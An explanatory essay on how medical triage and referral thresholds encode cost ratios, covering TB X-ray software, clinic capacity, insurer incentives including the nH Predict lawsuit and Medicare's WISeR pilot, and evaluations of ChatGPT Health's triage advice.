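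These results imply the model's own cost ratio. Raising the threshold from 51 to 68 misses about 22 more cases and loses 20.5 more QALYs, or about 0.93 per missed case. A loss of 0.93 QALYs is worth roughly $1,030, the price of 23 tests. In the model, a missed case is therefore as bad, on average, as about 23 false alarms, which is slightly below the range implied by the choice in Manila.

Adusi-Poku and colleagues recommend studying a threshold of 56 further before a national rollout. By their own measure, 51 comes out $6 better, effectively a tie. But their study recruited roughly equal numbers of people with and without TB, and they expect only about 10% of ordinary outpatients to have it. At 10%, if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, moving from 51 to 56 would avoid about 50 false alarms per extra missed case, and moving from 56 to 68 would avoid about 11. Someone who counts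 one missed case as equal to 23 false alarms would then clearly prefer 56. The recommendation may therefore be right for ordinary clinics, even though the study's sample doesn't show it.

The savings are less certain. The paper's totals match its unit prices only if the costs of existing care include $20.49 per X-ray and the software's costs don't, although the software needs an X-ray too. If both include it, a threshold of 56 would cost about $4,600 more than existing care, but would still be good value at about $450 per QALY gained. This possible error doesn't affect the comparison between thresholds, because all three need the same X-rays.

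The choice of threshold depends more on the factor of five, and the paper cites no data to support that number. With a factor of ten, the cost ratio would rise to about 53, and a threshold of 51 would be slightly better than 56 even where 10% of patients have TB. The model also understates the harm of a missed case, because it leaves out the people whom a missed patient infects. It understates the harm of a false alarm too, because it counts only the price of a test and not the patient's worry or lost time.

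The value of a QALY depends on national income, so a richer country using the same method and test price would choose a lower threshold for identical patients. This may be a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it means a poorer country accepts more missed cases because it has less money, even if its people are just as concerned about TB.

### Should age, HIV or earlier tuberculosis change the threshold?

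The same score can mean different risks in different people. TB leaves scars that look like active disease, so people who have had it before get more false alarms. In a South African study described by Chen and colleagues, the specificity of qXR was 87% in people who had never had TB and 37% in those who had. HIV can make TB harder to see on an X-ray. In Zambia, a tool detected 90% of TB cases in people without HIV and 82% in people with it.

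Sung and colleagues tested whether thresholds based on age and sex would work better than a single threshold for everybody. They looked for the score at which about 2% of each group would test positive, which means paying for 50 tests to find one case. The thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.53 for men aged 40 and over, compared with 0.52 and 0.89 for women in the same age groups.

The thresholds differ between groups, but they all apply the same cost ratio, 49. A woman of 60 who scores 0.8 would go home while a man of 25 who scores 0.5 would have a test, because his risk is higher. If the programme instead required the same sensitivity in every group, it would use more tests per case in some groups than in others.

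The benefit was small. At the same specificity, the group thresholds detected an estimated 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65. Sung and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to exaggerate the gain. They expect that using age and sex would cost very little, so detecting even two more cases in every 100 could be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues consider the gain small in operational terms and warn that separate thresholds can be difficult to manage.

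The Ugandan study couldn't settle the question for people with HIV, because nearly half of the participants didn't know their status. A lower threshold is probably the wrong remedy for many people with HIV anyway. WHO recommends immediate laboratory tests for those with TB symptoms or advanced HIV disease, and Chen and colleagues argue that a low X-ray score should never delay those tests.

The threshold is harder to set for people who have had TB before. A higher threshold would spare many of them an unnecessary test, but TB can come back, and in Uganda people who had been treated before were more likely to test positive. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one, which could separate scars from new disease without raising the threshold, but only if someone has kept the old X-ray.

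### Did patients have any say?

A local threshold can account for how common TB is, which software version a programme uses and how many samples its laboratory can handle. In Manila, setting the threshold locally avoided a default that would have missed a quarter of the known cases. The local decision-makers, however, were MSF's staff and the health officials they worked with.

Phillips and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had come for screening in Tondo and held group discussions with 19 community leaders. Only staff raised the threshold as an issue. Patients knew little about the software, and some thought a low score meant they had no disease at all. "It's computerized already, that's why it can detect all your diseases," one man said. Someone who believes that has little reason to return when a cough persists, so a missed case does more harm than the staff assumed.

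Chen and colleagues say that the people affected should help decide which trade-offs are acceptable. None of the Manila, Ghana or Uganda papers reports asking patients how many unnecessary tests they would accept to find one more case. They might accept more or fewer than the programme would. Some people in Tondo wanted a report that would clear them for work, so a false alarm could cost them wages while they waited for a result. Another man had been coughing for two weeks and came to avoid infecting the people he lived with, and the Ghana model leaves out that harm.

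## Should the threshold move with a hospital's capacity?

A false alarm can harm someone other than the patient referred. At a skin clinic with spare appointments, a false alarm takes some staff time and gives one person an anxious wait. At a full clinic, it also delays another patient's appointment, and that patient may have cancer. A hospital with a long queue therefore has a reason to set a higher threshold than a hospital with empty slots, even if their patients are identical. The tuberculosis project in Manila that Carnimeo and colleagues describe set its threshold to match what one laboratory could test.

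### What a slot is worth

A small weekly excess of referrals builds up into long waits. Suppose a clinic can see 100 patients a week and its triage tool refers 105. The queue grows by five a week, so after a year 260 people are waiting and each new patient, including those with cancer, waits 2.6 weeks longer than before. Raising the threshold to refer five fewer people a week would have prevented the delay.

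In intensive care, a delay can be more dangerous. *Watchful waiting in the ICU* explains that when ordinary wards are full, patients who are ready to leave intensive care may have to stay there. New patients then wait in the emergency department or go to a less suitable ward, and more of them may die.

The threshold formula can include this cost. Let S, for slot, be the harm to the patient who has to wait. Every referral uses a slot, whether or not the patient has the condition, so referral is worthwhile when

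p × B > (1 − p) × H + S

and the threshold becomes

threshold = (H + S) / (H + B)

Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 32 false alarms, so H is 1 and B is 32. In a clinic with free slots, S is zero and the threshold is 3%. In a full clinic, suppose the patient who has to wait has a 10% chance of cancer, and waiting would reduce the benefit of finding it by a quarter. S is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 32, or 0.8, and the threshold rises to 5.5%. A real hospital would struggle to estimate S, because a month's wait matters far more for a melanoma than for a basal cell carcinoma.

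### Net benefit when the slots run out

The usual net benefit formula assumes that someone sees every patient the tool refers. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources the "realized net benefit", and give formulae for calculating it before the hospital starts using a tool. In their example, a model recommends patients for intensive care in a hospital with only three available beds. If it recommends a fourth patient, she gets no bed, so she doesn't benefit from the recommendation even if it was correct.

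A limit like this can change which setting a party prefers. In the invented skin clinic, setting A refers 5,288 of 10,000 patients and the stricter setting B refers 2,914. Suppose the clinic has only 2,000 appointments and fills them in order of arrival.

| | Cancers found | False alarms seen | Referred but not seen | Net benefit at a 3% threshold | Net benefit at a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
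| Setting A | 222 | 1,778 | 3,288 | 167 | 213 |
| Setting B | 387 | 1,613 | 914 | 337 | 379 |

The party with the 0.5% threshold preferred setting A when appointments were unlimited, but with 2,000 appointments it prefers B by a wide margin. Both settings then fill every appointment, so the better one is whichever gives more of them to people who have cancer, regardless of the parties' cost ratios. The clinic would need about 5,170 appointments before this party preferred A again.

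Filling scarce slots in order of arrival is a poor method when the tool has already scored everyone. If the clinic saw the highest-scoring patients first, it would see the same 2,000 people at either threshold, and it should find more than 387 cancers. The threshold would then affect only what the clinic told the patients it didn't see.

Singh and colleagues also consider a more flexible limit that lets the hospital turn surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false alarm in a converted bed carries a higher penalty. If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold for an ordinary bed is 10%. If a false alarm in a converted bed does twice as much harm, the threshold for that bed is 2/11, or about 18%, so the hospital would use two thresholds on the same day.

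How much benefit a hospital loses depends on how often it runs out of slots. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied a model at Stanford Hospital that identifies patients at high risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can ask them what care they want. They simulated 5,000 days using data from 178 real admissions, and counted a patient as missed if the model flagged her correctly but staff had no time for her. The hospital achieved just under half of the possible benefit with time for one conversation a day, and nearly all of it with time for five, because few days had four or more suitable patients.

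The real loss is probably larger. The simulation limited only the number of correctly flagged patients staff could see, so false alarms never used up a slot, even though doctors can't tell in advance which flags are false. The cost ratio is also questionable, because Jung and colleagues measured benefit by health spending in the six months after discharge. By their figures, missing a patient costs an extra $8,472 and an unnecessary conversation costs $3,324, so one missed patient counts as much as about 2.5 false alarms. They acknowledge that spending is a stand-in for whether patients get the care they want, which is what matters.

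### Ranking patients or ruling them out

A hospital with too few slots can see the highest-risk patients first and keep everyone else on its list, or it can tell everyone else that they don't need to be seen. Two studies of Mirai, free software that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, show how much this choice matters. Each examined possible thresholds using 114,229 mammograms from 2006 to 2023.

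Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai to rank patients at an American hospital that mostly serves poorer people. They set the threshold to flag the 10% of women at highest risk because they expected the hospital to have room for about that many immediate readings and same-day follow-up scans. Women who got this faster service and needed more scans waited a median of 1.3 hours after the mammogram, compared with about 36 days for flagged women on ordinary days. Radiologists still read everyone else's mammograms, and there was no clear sign that those women waited longer than usual.

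The threshold flagged 12.7% of the women, and this group had 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. The other eight were in women below the threshold, and radiologists found those too.

*Triage with AI* looks at what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms.

| Score threshold | Mammograms nobody reads | Cancers among them | Cancers a radiologist would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
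| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves about 44,500 readings but misses 111 more cancers that a radiologist would have found, or about 400 readings saved for each extra missed cancer. The paper calls 0.20 mathematically optimal only because it maximises the Youden index. It also estimates that a threshold of 0.05 would cause no additional missed cancers overall. This estimate depends on radiologists finding 30% more cancers in the mammograms they still read, which the study assumes rather than shows. They might do so if they had more time for each mammogram.

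A tool that only ranks patients can have a high threshold without doing much harm. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, describe software that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays at Singapore's national COVID-19 screening centre. They chose a threshold that would avoid "unnecessary use of scarce healthcare resources". The tool missed 40 of 189 pneumonias, but it only moved suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologists' list. Radiologists still read the rest, and took seven minutes on average to complete a report, so a miss usually meant a short delay. If the centre had sent people home based on the tool's result alone, about a fifth of the patients with pneumonia would have left undiagnosed.

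### How workload has shaped the setting

Staff can also decide they have room for more false alarms. In a study of a commercial chest X-ray tool for primary care clinics in Singapore, Sim and colleagues lowered the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10, which raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2%. They accepted the extra false alarms because their priority was to miss as few abnormal X-rays as possible.

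The study's figures imply that specificity fell from about 85% to 72%. Among the study's 816 X-rays, the tool would find 24 more abnormal ones and raise 56 more false alarms, a little over two for each extra abnormal X-ray found. But about half of these X-rays were abnormal, because the researchers had selected them to cover a range of problems. In an ordinary clinic where only 10% were abnormal, the same change would raise about 21 more false alarms for each extra abnormal X-ray found. A clinic that planned its staffing from the study's sample would have far too few radiologists.

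A threshold chosen to fit the workload can still miss its target. Chung and colleagues mention an earlier mammography project that used past data to choose a threshold meant to flag 14% of patients, but it flagged 29% in practice.

Rudolph and colleagues made workload part of the rule for choosing a threshold. They used 15,786 routine chest X-rays to see how many alerts each threshold would produce, and set the limit where a 1% gain in sensitivity would raise the alert rate by more than 1%. The rule is easy to apply, but it implicitly sets how many extra alerts are acceptable to find one more case, and that number depends on how common the condition is. If both 1% figures are percentage points, the number is 20 when 5% of patients have the condition and 100 when 1% do, regardless of how serious the condition is.

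The supply of specialists affected the thresholds of a triage tool at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *Development of an Automated Triage System for Longstanding Dizzy Patients* (Romero‐Brufau, Macielak and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which uses a questionnaire to choose which specialists a patient with long-standing dizziness should see. The developers ran it on past patients, counted how many it would send to each specialist, and adjusted the thresholds to the number of appointments they expected to have. The tool could therefore require stronger evidence before sending a patient to a specialist with few openings, although every patient got at least one appointment. The thresholds were adjusted in advance, so they reflected expected shortages and not how busy the clinic was on a given day.

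In a test on 52 patients, the tool's choices agreed on average 79% of the time with those of an expert panel, which chose the ideal appointments for each patient. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to scarce appointments and some to the tool's mistakes, but the paper doesn't separate the two.

Emergency departments have less freedom to make people wait. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and modelled how AI assistance might change emergency triage. Per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than conventional triage and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are scenarios that depend on assumptions about prevalence and thresholds, not results from real departments. If the two ranges rise together, each additional critical illness found comes with three or four more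 false alarms. Most of the doctors and patients in the cancer surveys would accept far more than that.

A department with 200 visits a day would average about one or two of these extra false alarms a day. Even one can matter on a night when only one monitored bed is free, because the wrongly flagged patient can take that bed just before someone arrives with a heart attack.

### England's bowel test and the shortage of colonoscopies

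Capacity can determine a threshold for a whole country, as it has in England's bowel screening programme. The programme is lowering its threshold from 120 micrograms of blood per gram of stool to 80, the level Scotland has always used. The rollout may not finish until March 2028, so in late 2026 the threshold still depends on where a person lives. Lincolnshire was in the first wave of areas to change, according to United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026). Someone with a result of 100 is therefore due further tests in Lincolnshire but not in an area that has yet to change.

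The UK National Screening Committee says the change is gradual so that screening centres can recruit the staff they need. It cites University of Sheffield modelling in which screening at the lower threshold finds 663 more cancers a year. After 25 years, 867 fewer people would die from bowel cancer each year, partly because doctors would have removed more growths before they became cancerous.

The NHS estimates that its planned 35% increase in colonoscopies should find about 11% more cancers early (Bowel Cancer UK, *NHS to increase sensitivity of bowel cancer screening in England*, 2026). Each extra colonoscopy is therefore roughly a third as likely to find a cancer as an existing one. The extra colonoscopies may still be worthwhile, but this difference shows why a programme with too few colonoscopists would start with the people who have the most blood in their samples.

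According to Cancer Research UK, the committee considers a much lower threshold, 20 micrograms, optimal and recommends working towards it as colonoscopy and pathology services allow. A person with a result of 50 is above that threshold, but the programme won't refer her even after the rollout is complete.

### Does a capacity threshold hide rationing?

The case for taking capacity into account is that some patients will go without an appointment wherever the threshold is set. A clinic with 2,000 slots can't see 5,000 people. If the tool refers them all, who gets seen in time may depend on who was referred first, and a woman with an obvious melanoma could wait behind people with harmless moles. A higher threshold at least gives the slots to the people most likely to need them.

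The main objection to raising the threshold when capacity is short is that the patients who lose out do not know it. A woman on a waiting list knows that she needs an appointment. She can complain or go elsewhere, and the hospital's waiting-time figures include her. If the hospital instead raises its threshold until the queue disappears, the software labels her mole benign. She may then ignore it when it grows, and the figures will show no shortage of dermatologists.

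A hospital could also use its own understaffing to justify a high threshold. S is large in the formula because slots are scarce, but the hospital and its funders partly decide how scarce they are. Dermatologists take years to train, so in the short term S is the harm to the patient who has to wait. Over several years the hospital can add clinics, so S should then be no more than the cost of adding a slot.

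It is harder to establish whether a high threshold reduces the pressure to expand. The bowel programme suggests that openness helps, because anyone can compare the threshold of 80 with the committee's preferred 20 and ask when the staff will arrive. But openness didn't bring quick results, since the committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018 and England began the national change only in 2026.

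Software can also help reveal a shortage. *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* describes a model that works out the best admission and discharge policy for a given number of beds. In the model, cutting the number of beds from 35 to 30 led to about seven more deaths under the policy designed to minimise deaths, and about 11 more under the policy designed to do best financially. A manager could use the first figure to argue for more beds. But capacity doesn't settle whose costs count, since the same shortage caused more extra deaths when the hospital's finances came first.

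Capacity is therefore a good reason to change how soon a hospital sees a patient, but a poor reason to tell her she doesn't need to be seen. A hospital can separate these decisions by using two thresholds. The lower threshold, based on the harms to the patient, determines who needs an appointment, and the higher threshold determines who gets one this week. Patients between the two would get a later date or a cheaper alternative.

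A cheaper alternative can be worthwhile even if it doesn't always work. In the Stanford simulation, a follow-up service for patients who had gone home did more good than one extra slot a day on the ward, even if it succeeded with only half of the patients the ward had missed. A skin clinic might offer a second set of photographs after a few months, which would catch some of the moles that had changed. If the list of people between the two thresholds kept growing, the clinic would know how many more appointments it needed.

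## What happens when an insurer's costs set the threshold?

A patient whose doctor wants to refer her may still not see a specialist if her insurer won't pay. The insurer can require prior authorization, so the doctor needs its approval before treating her or ordering a test. It can set payment rules, such as covering a scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. It can also buy a triage service for its members, such as a symptom checker, and ask the supplier to send fewer members to hospital.

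Refusing care that a patient needs is a missed case, and paying for care she doesn't need is a false alarm. The threshold is how likely she must be to need the care before the insurer will pay for it.

The best-documented examples come from American court and government records. They concern insurers' decisions about whether to pay for care, not referrals by triage tools, but they show what a payer gains and loses from each kind of error.

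### When someone else pays for the missed case

Suppose an insurer counted only its own money. A skin appointment with a biopsy costs it C, and finding a cancer early saves L in later treatment. If q is the chance that the patient is still its customer when the later bills arrive, paying for the appointment saves the insurer money on average when

p × q × L > C

and the threshold becomes

threshold = C / (q × L)

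The next table uses invented figures of $500 for C and $50,000 for L.

| Chance that the patient is still a customer | Threshold | False alarms as bad as one missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 99 |
| 50% | 2% | 49 |
| 20% | 5% | 19 |

The harm from the cancer is the same in every row. Many Americans get insurance through an employer and may lose it when they change jobs, and most move to Medicare, the public programme, at 65. An insurer that pays for a 63-year-old's biopsy may therefore be saving Medicare money.

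An insurer's accounts can understate the harm of a missed cancer even if no patients switch insurers. A patient who dies soon after a late diagnosis may cost the insurer less than one who has years of treatment. If early detection saved the insurer less than the $500 cost of an appointment, no risk of cancer would be high enough to justify the appointment on financial grounds alone.

The insurer has more reason to avoid a miss when the harm comes quickly. If a symptom checker tells someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait, the insurer may be paying for intensive care within days. A public payer that covers people for the rest of their lives also pays for later treatment of the cases the tool misses.

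### Why an insurer should refuse some care

Unnecessary care can injure people, and the doctor who recommends it may earn a fee for it. One example is keyhole surgery to wash out or trim an arthritic knee. In a 2002 trial, patients who had this operation did no better than those who had sham surgery. An insurer that refuses to pay for the operation may be protecting the patient as well as its own money.

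An insurer's members also share the cost of false alarms. If an insurer with a million members pays for 100,000 unnecessary $500 appointments a year, it spends another $50 per member, which it would probably recover by raising premiums. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, makes a similar argument in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare coverage, partly to control spending, and that the government expects these insurers to review whether care is necessary.

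These are good reasons to count the cost of a false alarm, but they don't justify leaving out harms the insurer doesn't have to pay for when a case is missed.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. UnitedHealth accepts that it did not cover the later care and that Lokken appealed.

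The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so each extra day in a nursing facility costs the insurer money. In November 2023, Lokken's estate and other members sued over nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay.

In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing in which each side summarises its case, the members allege that nH Predict was the main factor in how much care UnitedHealth covered, that staff had to follow it exactly, and that the company issued new denials to people who had won their appeals. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection. For a projected 20-day stay, that is about five hours. If the target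 applied to the average stay, staff who let one patient stay longer would have to send another home earlier.

UnitedHealth says that nobody uses nH Predict to deny care. By its account, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide each one without relying on the tool. Coordinators do use nH Predict to plan patients' discharges and to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility.

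Even if this account is right and the physician sets the threshold for a denial, the tool could affect who loses coverage. A shorter projected stay may lead a coordinator to schedule a review sooner, and each review is another chance for a physician to end coverage.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims are about the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the members say it broke that promise. The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

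In the same court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and how much the company expected to save on care after hospital stays by buying naviHealth. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This doesn't show that the tool caused the rise, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time. Elkins did not make the company hand over the tool's data, rules or source code, so we may never learn from the case how the tool was tuned.

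The case was still a long way from trial in late 2026. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) says the members want compensation for having overpaid for their insurance. Compensation for the alleged wrong would therefore be based on what people paid in premiums, not on what happened to those who went without care. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed this in September and told both sides to propose new deadlines. UnitedHealth's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) notes that no court had yet approved the case as a class action. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the members had until 31 December 2026 to request that approval, and a trial could start around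 December 2027. Those dates may since have changed.

Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The Humana members who sued also allege that the company refuses to show patients their nH Predict reports. If so, a patient who wants to challenge a denial can't find out what the tool predicted for her.

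UnitedHealth also faces the opposite complaint from Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers, which are suing it for allegedly approving claims improperly (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and UnitedHealth only runs the plans, so the employer pays for a false alarm. The dispute may be more about billing than about unneeded care, and neither set of allegations is proven. But an insurer that considered only its own costs would approve claims more readily when an employer was paying than when it was paying itself.

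### Why successful appeals don't give an error rate

In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures Potter collects.

Out of every 100 denials, people appealed about 12 and won about ten. Nobody reviewed the other 88, so these figures don't show that 80% of all denials were wrong. The true share could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 88 were correct, to about 98%, if all 88 were mistakes.

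The "90% error rate" that news reports attribute to nH Predict is even less informative. It comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appeals succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Among 10,000 denials, that would be 18 reversals, two failed appeals and 9,980 cases that nobody checked. UnitedHealth disputes the allegations about reversals and says some of them seem to rest on market-wide data.

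The denials that people appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Patients with a strong case and a supportive doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than it would be for all denials. But a frail patient with no family may give up even if she clearly needs the care. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. The members suing UnitedHealth also allege that it pays claims in the late stages of appeal to prevent court review. If that is true, some reversals are a legal tactic and weak evidence of medical need.

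Even if independent doctors reviewed every denial, they would learn only what share of denials were wrong. To estimate the missed-case rate (the share of needed care that the insurer refused) and how much unneeded care it approved, they would also have to review a random sample of approvals.

The appeal figures do show how little a wrong denial can cost an insurer. If patients appeal only 12% of denials, the insurer keeps the savings from at least 88% of its mistaken denials, unless wrongly denied patients appeal more often than others or cost more to treat later.

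### WISeR pays companies a share of the savings

In traditional Medicare, the government pays the bills itself and rarely requires prior authorization. *WISeR* (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model) is a pilot that adds this requirement for selected services. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and is due to last six years, according to *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

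Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. McDermott+'s *Three key takeaways from the CMS Innovation Center's new WISeR Model* explains that the companies must already have done similar work for other payers, such as Medicare Advantage insurers. The services they review include knee surgery for arthritis, spinal fusion in the neck, and skin substitutes for wounds.

CMS pays each company a percentage of the money the company saves Medicare. Hall Render's *CMS Innovation Center* summary, *CMMI Launches WISeR Model to Target Waste and Inappropriate Services* (2025), explains that the savings come from refused requests that never turn into paid claims. An article in the National Law Review adds that CMS calculates the savings by multiplying the number of these requests by the average past payment for that service in the region.

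Suppose the average payment is $10,000 and the company's share is 10%. Both figures are invented, and the next table ignores any adjustments CMS makes.

| Company's decision | Fee if the patient needs the care | Fee if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | $0 | $0 |
| Refuses, and Medicare never pays | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The company earns a $1,000 fee when it misses a case and loses that fee when it raises a false alarm. If the patient's doctor gets a refusal reversed, the company loses the fee but pays no penalty. If about 10% of refusals were reversed, as in Medicare Advantage, it would keep an average of about $900 per refusal. The fee alone therefore gives it a reason to refuse every request.

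One remedy would be a penalty for each wrong refusal. In this example, the penalty would have to be $10,000 for the company to approve every request with at least a 10% chance of being necessary. If auditors caught only one wrong refusal in ten, the penalty would have to be $100,000.

CMS also limits the danger by excluding from the pilot emergency care, services that Medicare covers only for hospital inpatients, and anything that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. A wrong refusal should therefore do less harm than a missed melanoma, though someone who needs neck surgery may spend longer in pain. A company that refused everything would also presumably lose its contract. CMS (2025) announced the pilot as a way to help patients avoid unnecessary care as well as protect taxpayers' money.

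### Does a clinician have to make the decision?

Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when they decide whether care is necessary. Before an insurer denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision. An insurer therefore can't lawfully end someone's coverage just because similar patients went home after 14 days.

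State laws in Minnesota, Oregon and California require insurers to evaluate claims promptly, individually and by reasonable standards. Since January 2025, California has also allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary, regardless of the software's recommendation. But Judge Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides the older state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, and the same reasoning may apply to newer ones.

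These rules determine who makes the decision, but not how likely the patient must be to need the care. A physician can review every case individually and still apply a very high threshold. Small changes in strictness are also worth a lot of money. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Harvard professor Isaac Kohane says that a 3% fall in approval rates across the system "could redirect billions" of dollars. He has also shown that GPT-4 will argue for or against the same treatment depending on whose side it is told to take.

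Requiring a physician to review denials gives insurers a small financial reason to approve more care, because refusing then costs money. In the skin cancer example, a $100 review before each refusal would lower the insurer's threshold from 1% to 0.8%. The effect depends on the physician spending some time on the case. Potter describes a lawsuit against Cigna, another insurer, in which members allege that its doctors used software to deny claims in batches, at about one per second. Cigna is contesting the case. At that speed, a review would cost the insurer almost nothing, and the doctor would have no time to read the patient's notes.

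## What weights does a language model apply when nobody sets them?

People can ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital even if nobody has chosen a referral threshold for it. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learned to write replies from huge amounts of text. The chatbot's maker may never have decided how many unnecessary hospital visits are as bad as one missed emergency, but its advice still implies a cost ratio.

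The best-studied example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to see a clinician. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests, making 60 vignettes. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. The 16 combinations per vignette gave 960 responses.

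The tool had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had agreed on the right answer for each vignette, and for half of them they accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

In 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 83 of 128 patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. A single cost ratio can't describe this pattern, because dividing cases among four possible answers takes three thresholds. The tool seems to have had a low threshold for seeing a doctor and a high one for going to the emergency department. Someone who thought appointments were cheap and emergency visits expensive might choose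 the same thresholds. But Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the tool just tends to give middling answers, perhaps because very mild and very severe cases are rare in its training data.

The 64 emergency responses come from only four vignettes, and those four describe just two patients.

| Vignette | Responses that sent the patient to the emergency department | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack, with test results | 3 of 16 | 13 |
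| Severe asthma attack, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 0 |

The tool's sensitivity was therefore 13% for the asthma patient and 84% for the diabetic one, and the headline figure of 48% is the average of the two. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool got all 128 responses right. Adding those would raise its sensitivity to 83%. A reviewer pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that the tool was tested less thoroughly than the count of 960 responses suggests, since varying race, sex and so on hardly changed the advice.

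It is dangerous to tell someone to wait a day or two when his inhaler has stopped controlling his asthma, but two patients are too few to show how often the tool misses emergencies.

### Did the multiple-choice format cause the misses?

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to give its advice as a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first. OpenAI objected that people don't typically use the tool this way, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. The researchers had told their reviewers that a fixed format made the answers easier to compare, and acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording.

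Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) that the format caused much of the failure. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they worked, so they tested five other models on 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a clinician's direction. They presented each scenario both in the exam format and as a message a patient might type, with no restrictions on the answer. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the ordinary messages.

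The format made a much bigger difference in a separate experiment on the asthma case, where the researchers changed only how the model had to answer.

| Model | Recommended emergency care when choosing a letter | Recommended emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
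| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

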